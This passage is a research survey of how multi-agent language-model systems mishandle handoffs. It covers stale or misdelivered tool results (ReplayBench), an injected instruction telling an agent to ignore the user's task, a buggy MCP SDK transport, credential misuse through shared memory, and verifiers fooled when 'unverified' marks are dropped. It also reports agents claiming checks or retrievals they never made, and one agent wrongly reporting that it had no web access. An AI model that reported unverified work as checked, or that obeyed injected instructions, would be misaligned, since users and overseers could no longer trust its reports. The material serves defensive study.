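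The researchers derived 20 failure modes in three passes. First, they automatically tagged events, such as an agent submitting its work while still waiting for another agent's reply. They then annotated the behaviour they saw and merged similar tags until the categories stopped changing. Finally, they checked the most important tags against the containers' logs, because an agent that claims to have fetched a document may not have done so. Because there were so many runs, analysis agents did much of the tagging, and people checked as much of it as they could.

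The paper doesn't report how often each failure mode occurs. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur, partly because each model ran in software built around it, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the software's. The paper does give a few counts. For example, in 46 runs, a lead agent in OpenAI's Codex software contacted no other agents and never mentioned the ones listed as available.

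The researchers found no case in which an agent fetched a document again, or queried a system again, to test another agent's factual claim. Agents did repeat each other's calculations and ask each other awkward questions, but a false claim could still spread widely without being challenged. One agent could reach the web through a command-line program, but it tried only its built-in browsing tool, which the container blocked, and reported that it had no access. Reports like this led whole teams to agree that nobody could look anything up.

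Several of the 20 modes correspond to the four faults:

- *Scope distortion* occurs when a delegated task or a filing omits, changes or broadens a constraint that came with the original authority, such as a price ceiling. Losing the ceiling on the way is alteration. If the receiver then cites the original approval for a purchase above the ceiling, that is out-of-scope reuse.
- *Lineage discontinuity* means that nobody can trace a final record back through the delegations to the permission that started it. The record may be correct, but the bindings are missing, so a verifier cannot tell whether it is misattributed.
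- *Filing on unchecked corroboration* means treating a colleague's report of evidence as the evidence. The receiver credits a claim to a source that it has never seen.
- *Temporal-validity failure* means misjudging when an approval, a revocation or a policy takes effect relative to an action that nobody can undo. Acting on a lapsed approval is staleness. Acting today on an approval that starts tomorrow is out-of-scope reuse, since it never covered today's action.

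Shekkizhar and colleagues find no counterpart in MAST for lineage discontinuity or temporal-validity failure. Their transcripts illustrate neither of these modes nor scope distortion, so the evidence for these three is thinner than for the rest. The closest example of a lost constraint appears under another heading. A legal specialist approved a discount on condition that price protection lasted at most 12 months and renewals stayed under a 7% cap. The coordinator received the approval record but never passed it to the agent that kept the customer database, and the final entry failed the check for these limits.

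Unchecked corroboration is easier to see. A coordinator that had to establish the result of a football match filed its answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although it had opened none of the four. The sources were real and the answer was right, so the run received full marks. Another run contained a misattribution. An analyst presented text as "Exact retrieved FIFA lines" when a model had written it from search results, and cited a web address that was not in the raw response. The other agent objected, and the analyst withdrew the claim.

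A partial check can also leave the decision wrong. In a dispute over an online purchase, a platform's agent was holding $428 and had to decide whether to pay the seller or refund the buyer. It noticed that the two had given different tracking numbers and blocked the payment. It then accepted the seller's statement that the parcel's destination ZIP code matched the order, so it refused the refund and kept holding the money. The seller had altered this result in its message. Its own record gave a different ZIP code, but the platform's agent never asked for the record.

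Checks worked when the procedure required them. In one scenario, an agent could release a model file only after a numerical comparison that was tied to the file's hash. The first submission failed by a wide margin. Each new submission needed a new hash and was tested on new points, so an earlier pass could not carry over to a changed file. The agent approved the release after two later rounds showed no difference.

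### What "incorrect verification" covers

A failure label usually describes where something visibly went wrong, which may be long after the mistake. To find the original mistake, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and record the earliest fault in each whose consequences reached the final failure. Seven of the runs came from MAST's data and 88 from Who&When, a public collection in which people had already named the agent and step they held responsible.

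In all 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification", a verifier had approved something it should have rejected, but the errors had begun in five different ways.

| Where the error began | Runs | What the verifier would have had to examine |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information | 16 | The reasoning, from evidence the agent had not used |
| An agent invented a fact, a lookup or a check | 16 | The record of the call that supposedly produced it |
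| A handoff garbled or replaced the task | 6 | The user's original request |
| An agent misread or dropped an observation | 4 | The original tool output |
| The task description was defective from the start | 2 | The requirement itself, with whoever set it |

A better verifier prompt would be a poor general remedy, because a verifier that received a substituted task could check the solution flawlessly and still approve an answer to the wrong question. Invented values need a different remedy. In some runs, an agent passed a placeholder such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY to a tool, the tool reported success, and only the record of the call would have exposed the placeholder.

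The inventions are mostly misattribution, and the misread observations and garbled tasks are alteration. Together they account for at most 26 of the 44. The other 18 are poor decisions or poor instructions, which no binding between a result and its source would reveal. Staleness is absent from the list, but it had little chance to occur, because the runs consist of question answering and programming in closed environments, and none changed a system that anyone else was using.

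In 68 of the 95 runs, an observation or message that contradicted the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

Wang and colleagues also report that no response to a detected problem fully removed the error. But they studied only failed runs, so their sample probably leaves out teams that noticed and corrected their mistakes. The labels also call for some caution, because a language model assigned them and there is no figure for how often people would agree with them. In the 88 runs that allow a comparison with people, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human choice 52 times. The two choices need not match, because people marked the step whose correction would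 have avoided the failure, which can come later than the first error.

### Final answers that no agent gave

While annotating, Wang and colleagues noticed that many runs of Magentic-One ended in the same way. In this system, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a programmer and an agent that runs commands. The orchestrator keeps a progress ledger and regularly calls a language model to update it. In these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected the call with an error, which stopped the orchestrator. The script running the experiment then printed a line beginning "FINAL ANSWER", and the benchmark scored that line as the team's answer, although no agent had produced it.

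A plain text search found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, and a printed answer in 25 of them. This count does not depend on a model's judgement. The search found no such crash in the other 126 runs in Who&When, which came from a different system.

Human labelers blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. Some of those agents may well have made a serious mistake earlier in the run, but the answer that failed was not theirs, and neither the benchmark's score nor its label records the script's role. Ordinary software caused this misattribution, without any agent claiming anything false. The misattribution also affects research that relies on the labels, because a method for finding the agent at fault would score well here by blaming the web surfer for a rejected call to the model provider.

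The benchmark could easily have bound each answer to the agent step that produced it by accepting only answers that carried that step's identifier. It would then have marked these 25 runs as unfinished.

### Responses delivered to the wrong client

A released software library had a fault that could hand one agent's result to another. The library is the official TypeScript kit for building programs that use the Model Context Protocol. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the advisory for the fault also known as CVE-2026-25536, explains how it happened. The server side of the kit has an object called a transport, which receives requests and returns the responses. Some servers used a single transport for several clients. Suppose that two agents share such a server, one about to release a payments program and the other a website:

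1. The payments agent asks for its test report. Its client numbers requests from 0 upwards, and this one is number 3. The transport notes that response 3 belongs on the payments agent's connection.
2. Before the report is ready, the website agent asks for its own. Its client also started at 0, and this request happens to be number 3 as well.
3. The transport overwrites its note, so that response 3 now belongs on the website agent's connection.
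4. The payments report is ready. The transport looks up number 3 and sends the report to the website agent.
5. The website agent is waiting for response 3 and receives one.

The report is genuine and unaltered, and a signature over its text would still be valid. The number that should have tied the response to its request did match, but it was unique only within one client. A verifier would catch the substitution if the report named the program tested and the verifier compared that name with the program about to be released. (ReplayBench, a benchmark discussed below, delivers genuine results to the wrong task on purpose.)

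This happened only if the clients sent requests at the same time with overlapping numbers. Sharing a transport was most common on servers that keep no record of a client between requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and gives the fault a severity of 7.1 out of 10. It lists the harm to confidentiality as high and to integrity as low, which suits a leak of private data. For an agent that acts on whatever it receives, the harm to integrity may well be greater than the harm to confidentiality.

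Version 1.26.0, published in February 2026, raises an error when such a server tries to use one transport for a second request, which prevents the silent misdelivery. The developer has to create a new transport for each request. Programs built on the kit also had the problem. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) reports that mcp-handler, a separate package, accepted the faulty versions until its own version 1.1.0.

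A related fault concerns LangGraph, a library for building agents from connected steps. A program can run the same agent several times at once and receive each run's messages as a separate stream. *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a discussion on the forum of LangChain, the library's developer, explains how these streams can mix. Each run creates a handler that puts messages into that run's own queue, and adds it to a list of handlers. If two runs share the object that manages these handlers, they also share the list, although the code appears to give each run its own. The library passes on the original list instead of a copy, so both handlers are in the same list and messages from one run can end up in the other's queue.

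An extra copy delivered by a handler could be harder to notice than the transport fault, because the stream that should receive the original still does. In the transport fault, the payments agent's report went elsewhere, so the agent might notice that it had not arrived. The remedy for both faults is to keep the state of separate runs apart, since a check on the content alone would find nothing wrong.

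### What records can show

These sources do not show what share of handoffs are faulty. Calculating that share would require counting all handoffs, including those in successful runs, but Wang and colleagues started from failures. GitHub's advisory gives no count of actual misdeliveries. An operator could not easily reconstruct them, because the old versions raised no error when a response went to the wrong client. The errors that appear after the upgrade show that a server tried to reuse a transport, but not whether it ever sent a client the wrong result.

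*MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing and observing teams of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. It also asked three other language models to classify the failures, giving them the final response and the correct answer. The models disagreed on the finer causes, even with the same inputs and definitions, so counts of specific causes depend partly on which model labels the failures.

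Counts of zero also need careful interpretation. If none of 2,500 independent runs contained a repeated lookup, the true rate would be below about 0.12% at 95% confidence. The runs in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues are not independent, since they reuse 488 scenarios and a few models, and automatic tagging may have missed some lookups. It is reasonable to conclude that these agents almost never checked a colleague's source unprompted, but the data don't support a precise rate.

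A gap in a log is even weaker evidence. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared agents' claims with their recorded actions and flagged any claim that no action supported. They warn that missing log entries can make an honest claim look invented. They checked the flags by hand before using them.

In one recorded run, no agent on the team was supposed to have web access, and ordinary network requests failed. One agent still reported the result of the World Cup final as "live retrieval". It had called its model provider's service, which it needed in order to run and which also offers web search. A verifier that checked only for the use of a browsing tool would have found none and concluded that the agent had made the result up.

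The size of the problem depends on how complete the log is. Suppose that agents make 1,000 claims about calls, that 50 of the claims are invented, and that the log misses 10% of real calls. The log then has no entry for the 50 invented claims or for 95 of the 950 true ones. Only about a third of these 145 claims are invented because, as with a verifier's false alarms, true claims far outnumber invented ones to begin with.

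If the log misses only 1% of real calls, the share rises to 84%. It reaches 100% only if the log misses none, so every call must pass through a recorder that the agents cannot bypass, such as the separate service in Ghosh's protocol. If the recorder also numbers its entries consecutively, deleting one later leaves a visible gap, but the numbering does not reveal a call that never reached the recorder.

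## ReplayBench: genuine results delivered to the wrong task

A customer asks an agent to cancel order 2941. Before the agent acts, it receives the status of order 1837, retrieved earlier for a separate task. The status report is genuine and unaltered, but the agent takes it as evidence for its own task and cancels order 1837. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *TRAP* and built the ReplayBench benchmark to measure how often agents make this mistake. To test for it, they use *replay*, which means storing a real result and delivering it again where it does not belong.

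The study is about tool results that cross from one task to another. It does not test messages between agents, but the same fault arises wherever agents share a queue, a cache or a memory, because one agent can pick up a result meant for another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) explains that if a cache's lookup key leaves out the customer or the session, two users can share an entry, and one user's agent gets the other's data. Zhi and colleagues also cite the MCP transport fault and a report of mixed state in LangGraph.js as early signs of the problem in released software.

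### How the benchmark creates the fault

In the paper's notation, a task calls a tool *f* with arguments *x*ₛ and gets the result *r*ₛ = *f*(*x*ₛ). The context *C* covers the task, the state of outside systems and the point that the work has reached. *B*(*r*, *C*) is 1 if the result is correctly bound to that context and 0 if it is not. *Tool-result misbinding* occurs when an agent in a target context *C*ₜ uses a result from a source context *C*ₛ for which

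*B*(*r*ₛ, *C*ₛ) = 1 but *B*(*r*ₛ, *C*ₜ) = 0.

Every case meets the integrity condition, one of the four for accepting a result. The researchers compare the stored result with the original by hash before they deliver it, so a verifier that checked only the content hash would accept every result. Each of the benchmark's four templates breaks one of the other conditions. The examples below come from its file-sharing scenario, in which an agent confirms that a file has been approved and then shares it.

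| Template | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | The approval for report-north reaches a task that should share report-south | Misattribution |
| Changed context | The approval for report-north returns after somebody has revoked it | Staleness |
| Repeated effect | The approval for report-north returns after the agent has already shared the file | Out-of-scope reuse |
| Wrong order | The approval for report-north returns after a cancellation | Staleness |

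The templates do not match the four faults exactly. A wrong-task result also becomes out-of-scope reuse once the agent relies on it for report-south. The repeated effect is out-of-scope reuse when the agent uses an approval for one share to make a second, which the approval never covered, but a replayed status of "not yet shared" would be stale. The wrong-order template is also out-of-scope reuse in the version where a result arrives before a step it depends on, because the result was never valid at that point.

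A stored result can reach the target task by three routes. In *durable recovery*, a database keeps the result and a recovery program later hands it to the target task. In *queue redelivery*, a worker serving the target task takes the result from a queue. In *cache resume*, the target task restores a saved session that contains the result. The benchmark uses imitations of all three, so it does not show that any particular product has the fault. The route made little difference. With GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing, every route delivered the result every time, and between 70% and 100% of trials ended in an error.

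ReplayBench follows each case through four stages, which in the example of the two orders would be:

1. Delivery: the status of order 1837 becomes visible to the agent that should cancel 2941.
2. Wrong action: the agent calls the cancellation tool for 1837.
3. Acceptance: the program that executes tool calls lets the call through.
4. Final-state error: a separate checker reloads the stored data and finds that 1837 is cancelled.

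All trials run in a sandbox with simulated tools. The rates count only valid trials, which exclude those that the model's provider blocked and those with an empty response, so a provider's content filter cannot make a model look more careful than it is.

### Wrong-task replay across eight models

The main experiment used the wrong-task template with eight models, three agent frameworks (LlamaIndex, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK) and seven scenarios, from email to security operations. That makes 168 combinations, usually with ten trials each. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 combinations every valid trial ended in an error.

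| Model | Mean final-state error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 | 0.933 to 0.995 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.943 | 0.838 to 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 | 0.790 to 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.843 | 0.738 to 0.924 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 | 0.643 to 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.610 | 0.486 to 0.733 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 | 0.124 to 0.324 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.048 |

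The choice of model explains about 74% of the variation in error rate between combinations, the scenario 6% and the framework less than 1%. Claude Opus 5 made no error in 19 of its 21 combinations, and the other two, both in security operations, had an error rate of 0.2. The framework can still matter in a particular case. In the email scenario, Gemini-3.8-Flash never made the error with LlamaIndex but always made it with the OpenAI Agents SDK.

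However, a rate from ten trials is imprecise. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.70 in file sharing with LlamaIndex (interval 0.40 to 0.89), which rose to 0.87 when the researchers extended the test to 30 trials. The broad contrast between models is much more reliable than the rate for any single combination.

Nearly every result reached the agent, and nearly every wrong action an agent attempted changed the stored data. The execution program did not check bindings in these runs, so the model was the only verifier, which explains why the choice of model matters so much.

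The wording of the task probably raises the error rates. In an email case that Zhi and colleagues quote, the user tells the agent to verify attachment B first, but adds that if that check is still in progress and the session already shows an approved object, "you may act now using that object_id". The replayed result shows an approval for attachment A. An agent that sends attachment A does the wrong thing for the task, but it is using a permission that the user gave it. The models that did not send it had to infer that the user still meant attachment B. Running the same cases without that permission would show how much of the error rate depends on it.

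### The full-benchmark mean of 0.989

Zhi and colleagues also give a mean of 0.989 for the full benchmark. It comes from GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex alone, so it is not comparable with the 0.649 for eight models and three frameworks. The full run covers 19 scenarios, four templates and three routes, which makes 228 combinations. In the 57 wrong-task combinations the mean was 0.954. In the other 171, which cover changed context, repeated effects and wrong order, every trial ended in an error:

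(57 × 0.954 + 171 × 1) / 228 ≈ 0.989

Three quarters of the mean therefore comes from templates on which this model always failed. A language model rarely behaves the same way 1,710 times out of 1,710, so it probably lacked the information it needed to succeed. An approval for the right file reads the same whether or not somebody has since revoked it, so the inputs are again identical. The approval that Zhi and colleagues print does carry an epoch label, which marks the period in which it was valid, but the label helps only an agent that knows the current epoch.

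Other models did little better on these three templates. ReplayBench tested each template in the file-sharing scenario with all eight models and three frameworks, for 24 combinations per template. Every trial ended in an error in 22 of the combinations for changed context and in 21 for each of the other two templates. Several of the exceptions involved Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-Max never acted on a wrong-task result in this scenario but always failed on these three templates. It may have detected wrong-task results because they named the wrong file, a clue that is absent when the result names the right one.

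### Showing the agent that a result is out of date

Zhi and colleagues supplied the missing clue in the file-sharing scenario by adding three fields to the replayed results: the result's age, its epoch and the version of the state it describes. They varied how old the result was and whether GPT-5.5 could see the fields. Seeing the fields reduced errors only for very old results, where the error rate fell from 1.0 to 0.60. For fresh and moderately old results, the error rate was 1.0 whether or not the fields were visible.

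These trials support age fields less strongly than they appear to. Each condition had ten trials, and if the fields had no effect, all four correct runs would still have fallen in the condition with visible fields about 4% of the time. The age field also contained "high_stale", a verdict the agent only had to read, whereas a version number would have required a comparison with the current version. The trials also used the wrong-task template, so the agent should have rejected even the fresh results.

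An explicit notice of revocation worked better. The agent received a genuine approval for one file while its task concerned another. Without the notice, it always shared the wrong file. When the message also stated that the earlier authorisation had been revoked, the rate fell to 0.20. In one successful run, the agent noted that "authorization is currently revoked" and did nothing. In a failed run, it received a similar notice but shared the file anyway, without mentioning the revocation.

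In a third condition, the resource had changed in some other way, and the error rate was still 1.0. Zhi and colleagues define this condition as a change without explicit notice to the model, but in the run they describe, the model does see that the resource has changed. The agent could not have avoided the error if it had no notice, and if it did have notice, a general remark that something had changed was not enough to make it doubt the approval.

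The similarity between the two tasks affected whether GPT-5.5 accepted a result in the email scenario, but not in the file-sharing scenario. In email, it usually accepted results from similar tasks but always rejected a calendar check offered as evidence for an attachment. In file sharing, it accepted a check on the recipient of a payment as approval to share a report in every trial. Whether the two objects had similar names made no clear difference in either scenario.

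### Injected instructions are a different test

Developers already test agents against prompt injection, so it matters whether a model that passes those tests is also safe from replay. Zhi and colleagues compared injection and replay on the same cases. To create the injection, they added one field to the replayed approval, telling the agent to ignore the user's task and immediately act on the other task's object.

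| Model | Replay, email | Replay, files | Injection, email | Injection, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 resisted every injection but often acted on the plain replay. The injected message contains everything in the replayed one, including the misplaced approval, plus a hostile instruction. In the email case that the researchers examined closely, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected the added instruction, verified the right attachment again and sent nothing. With the approval alone, it sent the wrong attachment. The hostile instruction apparently made the model more cautious, and the replay without it contained nothing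 suspicious. A filter that searches tool output for planted instructions would also pass a replayed result, because the result contains none.

### Shared memory without an attacker

ReplayBench delivers a misplaced result in almost every trial, so its error rates apply only once delivery has already gone wrong. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured both steps for agents that keep one memory for many users. They write the share of runs that do harm as

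Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse | exposure) × Pr(change | misuse)

where exposure means that another user's login reaches the agent's prompt, misuse that the agent acts in that user's account, and change that the account differs afterwards. The same reasoning applies to replay. If a system misdelivers one result in 10,000 and the agent then errs 65% of the time, about one task in 15,000 ends badly, assuming that each task uses one result.

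In a simulated environment with 99 users, a shared store retrieved another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task needed. DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in 0 of 60 runs when the retrieved notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's, worded as the user's own record. Each of seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Some runs passed the environment's official check even though the agent had acted in the wrong account, so it is necessary to check the other user's data separately.

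Stating in plain words who owned each login reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, with the notes otherwise identical. It also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks successfully when the memory was sound. When the notes named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned, so the name has to come from the system that authenticated the user.

A name worked surprisingly well there, given that the replayed approvals in ReplayBench also name their object and most models acted on them anyway. The difference may be partly because the agents in So and colleagues' study could look up the right password, whereas the quoted ReplayBench task offers the visible approval as an acceptable substitute for a pending check.

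Names do not help when the reused item is a user's convention rather than an account. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital database agent whose user explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong count. This is out-of-scope reuse, because the definition was right for the person who gave it. With GPT-4o, such notes changed the answers later users received in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose related pairs of tasks by hand, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use. When a second model removed personal conventions before storage, the rate fell from 57% to 6% for a shared chat, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the hospital databases, where the stored records also contain code.

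### Three checks outside the model

Zhi and colleagues put three deterministic checks in the tool gateway, the program that relays an agent's tool calls and their results. They did not change the model's prompt.

| Check | What the gateway requires | Where it stops a replayed result |
|---|---|---|
| Call-identifier binding | The result carries the identifier of the call that the task is waiting for | Before delivery |
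| Single-use ticket | Every action that changes something presents an unused ticket from the same session | At acceptance |
| State version | The version attached to the result is the object's current version | At acceptance |

Each check reduced final-state errors to zero in every test, but only call-identifier binding kept the agent from seeing the misplaced result. With tickets or versions, the agent saw the result, believed it and attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, and the gateway refused. That refusal is enough only if the sole possible harm is a tool call. If, instead of sharing a file, the agent tells a colleague that report-south has approval, it calls no guarded tool, so neither a ticket nor a version check intervenes and the colleague receives the false claim as the agent's result.

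Call identifiers are already common. The Model Context Protocol (2024) requires each response to carry the identifier of its request, and forbids reusing an identifier within a session. As the MCP transport fault showed, uniqueness within a session is not enough when tasks share a store, and the gateway needs identifiers that are unique across all of those tasks. The identifier also does not reflect later events. It still matches if somebody revokes an approval a minute after the right call produced it.

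State versions cover that case because a revocation, a cancellation or a completed action raises the object's version number. A change can still happen between the check and the write, which needs a separate fix. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to medical devices. Its gateway rejected a proposal tied to version 1 of the device data once version 2 was current. Why versions also stopped wrong-task replay in ReplayBench is less clear. If nobody has changed report-north since its approval, its current version number still matches the one recorded then. Either some event in the test raised the number, or the gateway also compared something else.

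Zhi and colleagues also tried a simpler check, that the result and the task concern the same object. It stopped the wrong-task case, in which one names report-north and the other report-south. It failed on repeated effects because the old approval, the task and the second share all concern report-north, and the comparison does not record that the agent has already shared the file. It also allowed the forbidden action in all ten changed-context trials and all ten wrong-order trials. The final-state error rate for those two templates was still zero, because the test procedure reset the sandbox before the checker read it. Zhi and colleagues warn against counting this as a success.

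### Where the record of use has to be

A single-use ticket works only if a system outside the agent records that the agent has used it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that return to a saved checkpoint after a crash. In their example, an agent pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The restored agent has no memory of the payment, so it pays again with a newly generated reference number, and the bank treats this as a new transaction. The duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

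Restoring an agent can bring back a used one-time approval in the same way. The restored agent has a manager's permission to delete one customer's data but does not remember using it, so an employee can direct it to delete another customer's data. A server that checked only the signature accepted the used approval in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. The experiments are small and use one model, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's judgement, because the signature remains valid after the first use.

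For payments and similar operations, the usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the restored agent puts a new reference number in the content, or retries in the next window, the hash changes and the service treats the retry as a new request. The key therefore has to come from a record of the operation that survives the restore. Many services also don't accept keys. Agents used keys when they could in the tools that *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested, but only two of the eleven operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted them.

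### How far the tests of the checks reach

All the tests of the ReplayBench checks used GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. They covered wrong-task replay in email and file sharing, and the other three templates only in file sharing. Changing the model would probably matter little, because the gateway's rules don't depend on the model's judgment. Changing the tools could matter more, because someone has to decide which events raise an object's version, and it is easy to miss an event in a system with hundreds of tools.

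Each check refused none of its 50 legitimate actions (ten valid trials for each of five combinations of scenario and template), which is compatible with a true rate of false rejections of up to about 6%. The legitimate actions were also easy to accept, because after blocking the replay, the researchers switched it off, reset the sandbox and let the agent obtain a fresh approval. They did not test a task that crashes, resumes and needs its own earlier result, which is the situation developers build recovery stores and queues to handle. If the resumed task makes its call again under a new identifier, strict call-identifier binding would reject the task's own earlier result along with results from other tasks.

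## Summaries that drop the word "unverified"

Every result that ReplayBench misdelivered was an exact copy of the original. But agents also summarise what they pass on, and a summary can repeat a claim but omit that nobody has checked it. For example, a planning agent might write that a refund is authorised and mark the claim as unverified. A second agent might then shorten this to "refund authorised", leading the verifier to approve the refund.

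Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this *verification-status laundering*. It is a form of alteration, and it needs no attacker.

The idea slightly predates the measurements. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe how a poorly supported claim gains credibility by passing through a trusted interface. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss of uncertainty at handoffs. Hu measured how much this loss changes a verifier's decisions.

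### Four versions of one note

Hu wrote 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones. One risky action gives a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard, and another approves a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. The risky actions are legitimate if their authorisation has been verified. Otherwise, a verifier should refuse them or refer them to someone else. The safe actions are routine, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. The verifier is a model, and it reads each request along with one of four notes.

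| Condition | What the note adds to the request |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing about authorisation |
| Marked unverified | The planner asserts that the action is authorised, and a mark says "unverified" |
| Mark lost | The action is authorised |
| Marked verified | The action is authorised, and a mark says "verified" |

If *p* is the approval rate in each condition, three differences follow:

Δ_status = *p*(mark lost) − *p*(marked unverified)

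Δ_claim = *p*(mark lost) − *p*(no claim)

Δ_verify = *p*(marked verified) − *p*(mark lost)

The first is the effect of dropping the word "unverified". The second is how much a bare claim raises approval compared with no claim, and the third is how much adding "verified" to a bare claim raises approval.

For the nine open-weight models, the approval rate is the model's average probability of answering "approve" rather than "refuse" across the actions. A rate of 60% can therefore mean that the probability of approval was slightly above half on nearly every action. A program that always took the likelier answer would then approve nearly all of them. For the two hosted models, Hu sampled five answers per case and counted the approvals.

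### How the verifiers reacted

These are the approval rates for the 40 risky actions. The last column gives Δ_status in percentage points.

| Verifier | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark lost | Marked verified | Δ_status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% | +38 |
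| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% | +89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% | +55 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% | +23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% | +11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% | +93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% | +52 |

The two largest Qwen models, Llama and both hosted models clearly responded to the mark. Most of the other verifiers approved the marked claim anyway. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when the note made no claim and 99% when it made a claim marked unverified. A Δ_status near zero is a bad result for such a verifier, because preserving the mark would not help.

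A verifier can have a large Δ_status even if it was careless to begin with. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions with no claim of authorisation. Adding a claim marked "unverified" pushed approval far below that level, and adding the bare claim raised it somewhat above. About three quarters of its 89-point Δ_status therefore comes from losing the warning, and the rest from the claim itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the warning accounts for about a third of Δ_status and the claim for two thirds.

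Between the second and third versions, Hu removed the attribution to the planner as well as the word "unverified". A separate test of wording shows that attribution alone affects some models. Llama's approval rate was 60% for the bare claim, 19% with a note that only attributed the claim to the requester, and 5% with "unverified". For Qwen2.5-14B, run at lower numerical precision, the figures were 98%, 87% and 16%. The attribution therefore lowered approval by 41 percentage points for Llama but by only 11 for Qwen, which still approved most claims unless they were marked "unverified".

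Hu also tested two existing benchmarks, keeping the attribution and dropping only the mark, and the average shift was smaller. Approval rose from 23% to 30% for harmful prompts from WildGuard and from 63% to 74% for unsafe tool calls from ATBench. These benchmarks test the effect of dropping the mark less cleanly, because a verifier should refuse to help with phishing regardless of any authorisation claimed in the note. But they show that claims influence decisions on cases Hu did not write. On WildGuard, approval nearly doubled, from 16% with no claim to 30% with the bare claim.

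On the 40 risky actions, the open-weight verifiers treated a bare claim almost like a verified one, with rates within 6 points of each other. If a summariser drops "verified" from one note and "unverified" from another, the two notes can become identical, and then no verifier can tell them apart from the text alone. Even when a note kept the word "verified", these verifiers could not check whether it was accurate.

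### Where the mark disappears

Hu collected 60 summaries and 250 memory notes, each set from five models, to find out whether ordinary agents lose the mark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled each text without knowing which model wrote it. The status counted as *preserved* if a reader would see that the authorisation was unconfirmed, *weakened* if only an attribution or a soft request to confirm remained, and *lost* if the text stated authorisation as fact. A fourth label covered texts that no longer claimed authorisation.

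The summaries dropped the "unverified" status in 10% to 13% of cases, or 17% counting those that only weakened it. Memory notes dropped it far more often, and the difference appeared even when a single model wrote both.

| Model | Summaries that lost the status | Memory notes that lost the status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% of 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% of 50 |
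| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% of 50 |

Llama was among the best models at writing summaries but the worst at writing memory notes. The task therefore matters as much as the model, and an operator who tests only the summariser could miss most of the losses. The average for summaries is also a poor guide to how a typical model performs, since nearly all the losses came from the smallest model.

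The measured loss rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini labeled 75% of the same summaries as having lost the status, about six times as many as the two stronger models did. Searching for the word "unverified" also overcounts losses, because a summary can state that nobody has confirmed the claim without using that word. The word was missing from 74% of Qwen2.5-14B's memory notes, but only 44% had lost its meaning. The two stronger models agreed on 93% of the memory notes, though Hu had no human labels to compare them with.

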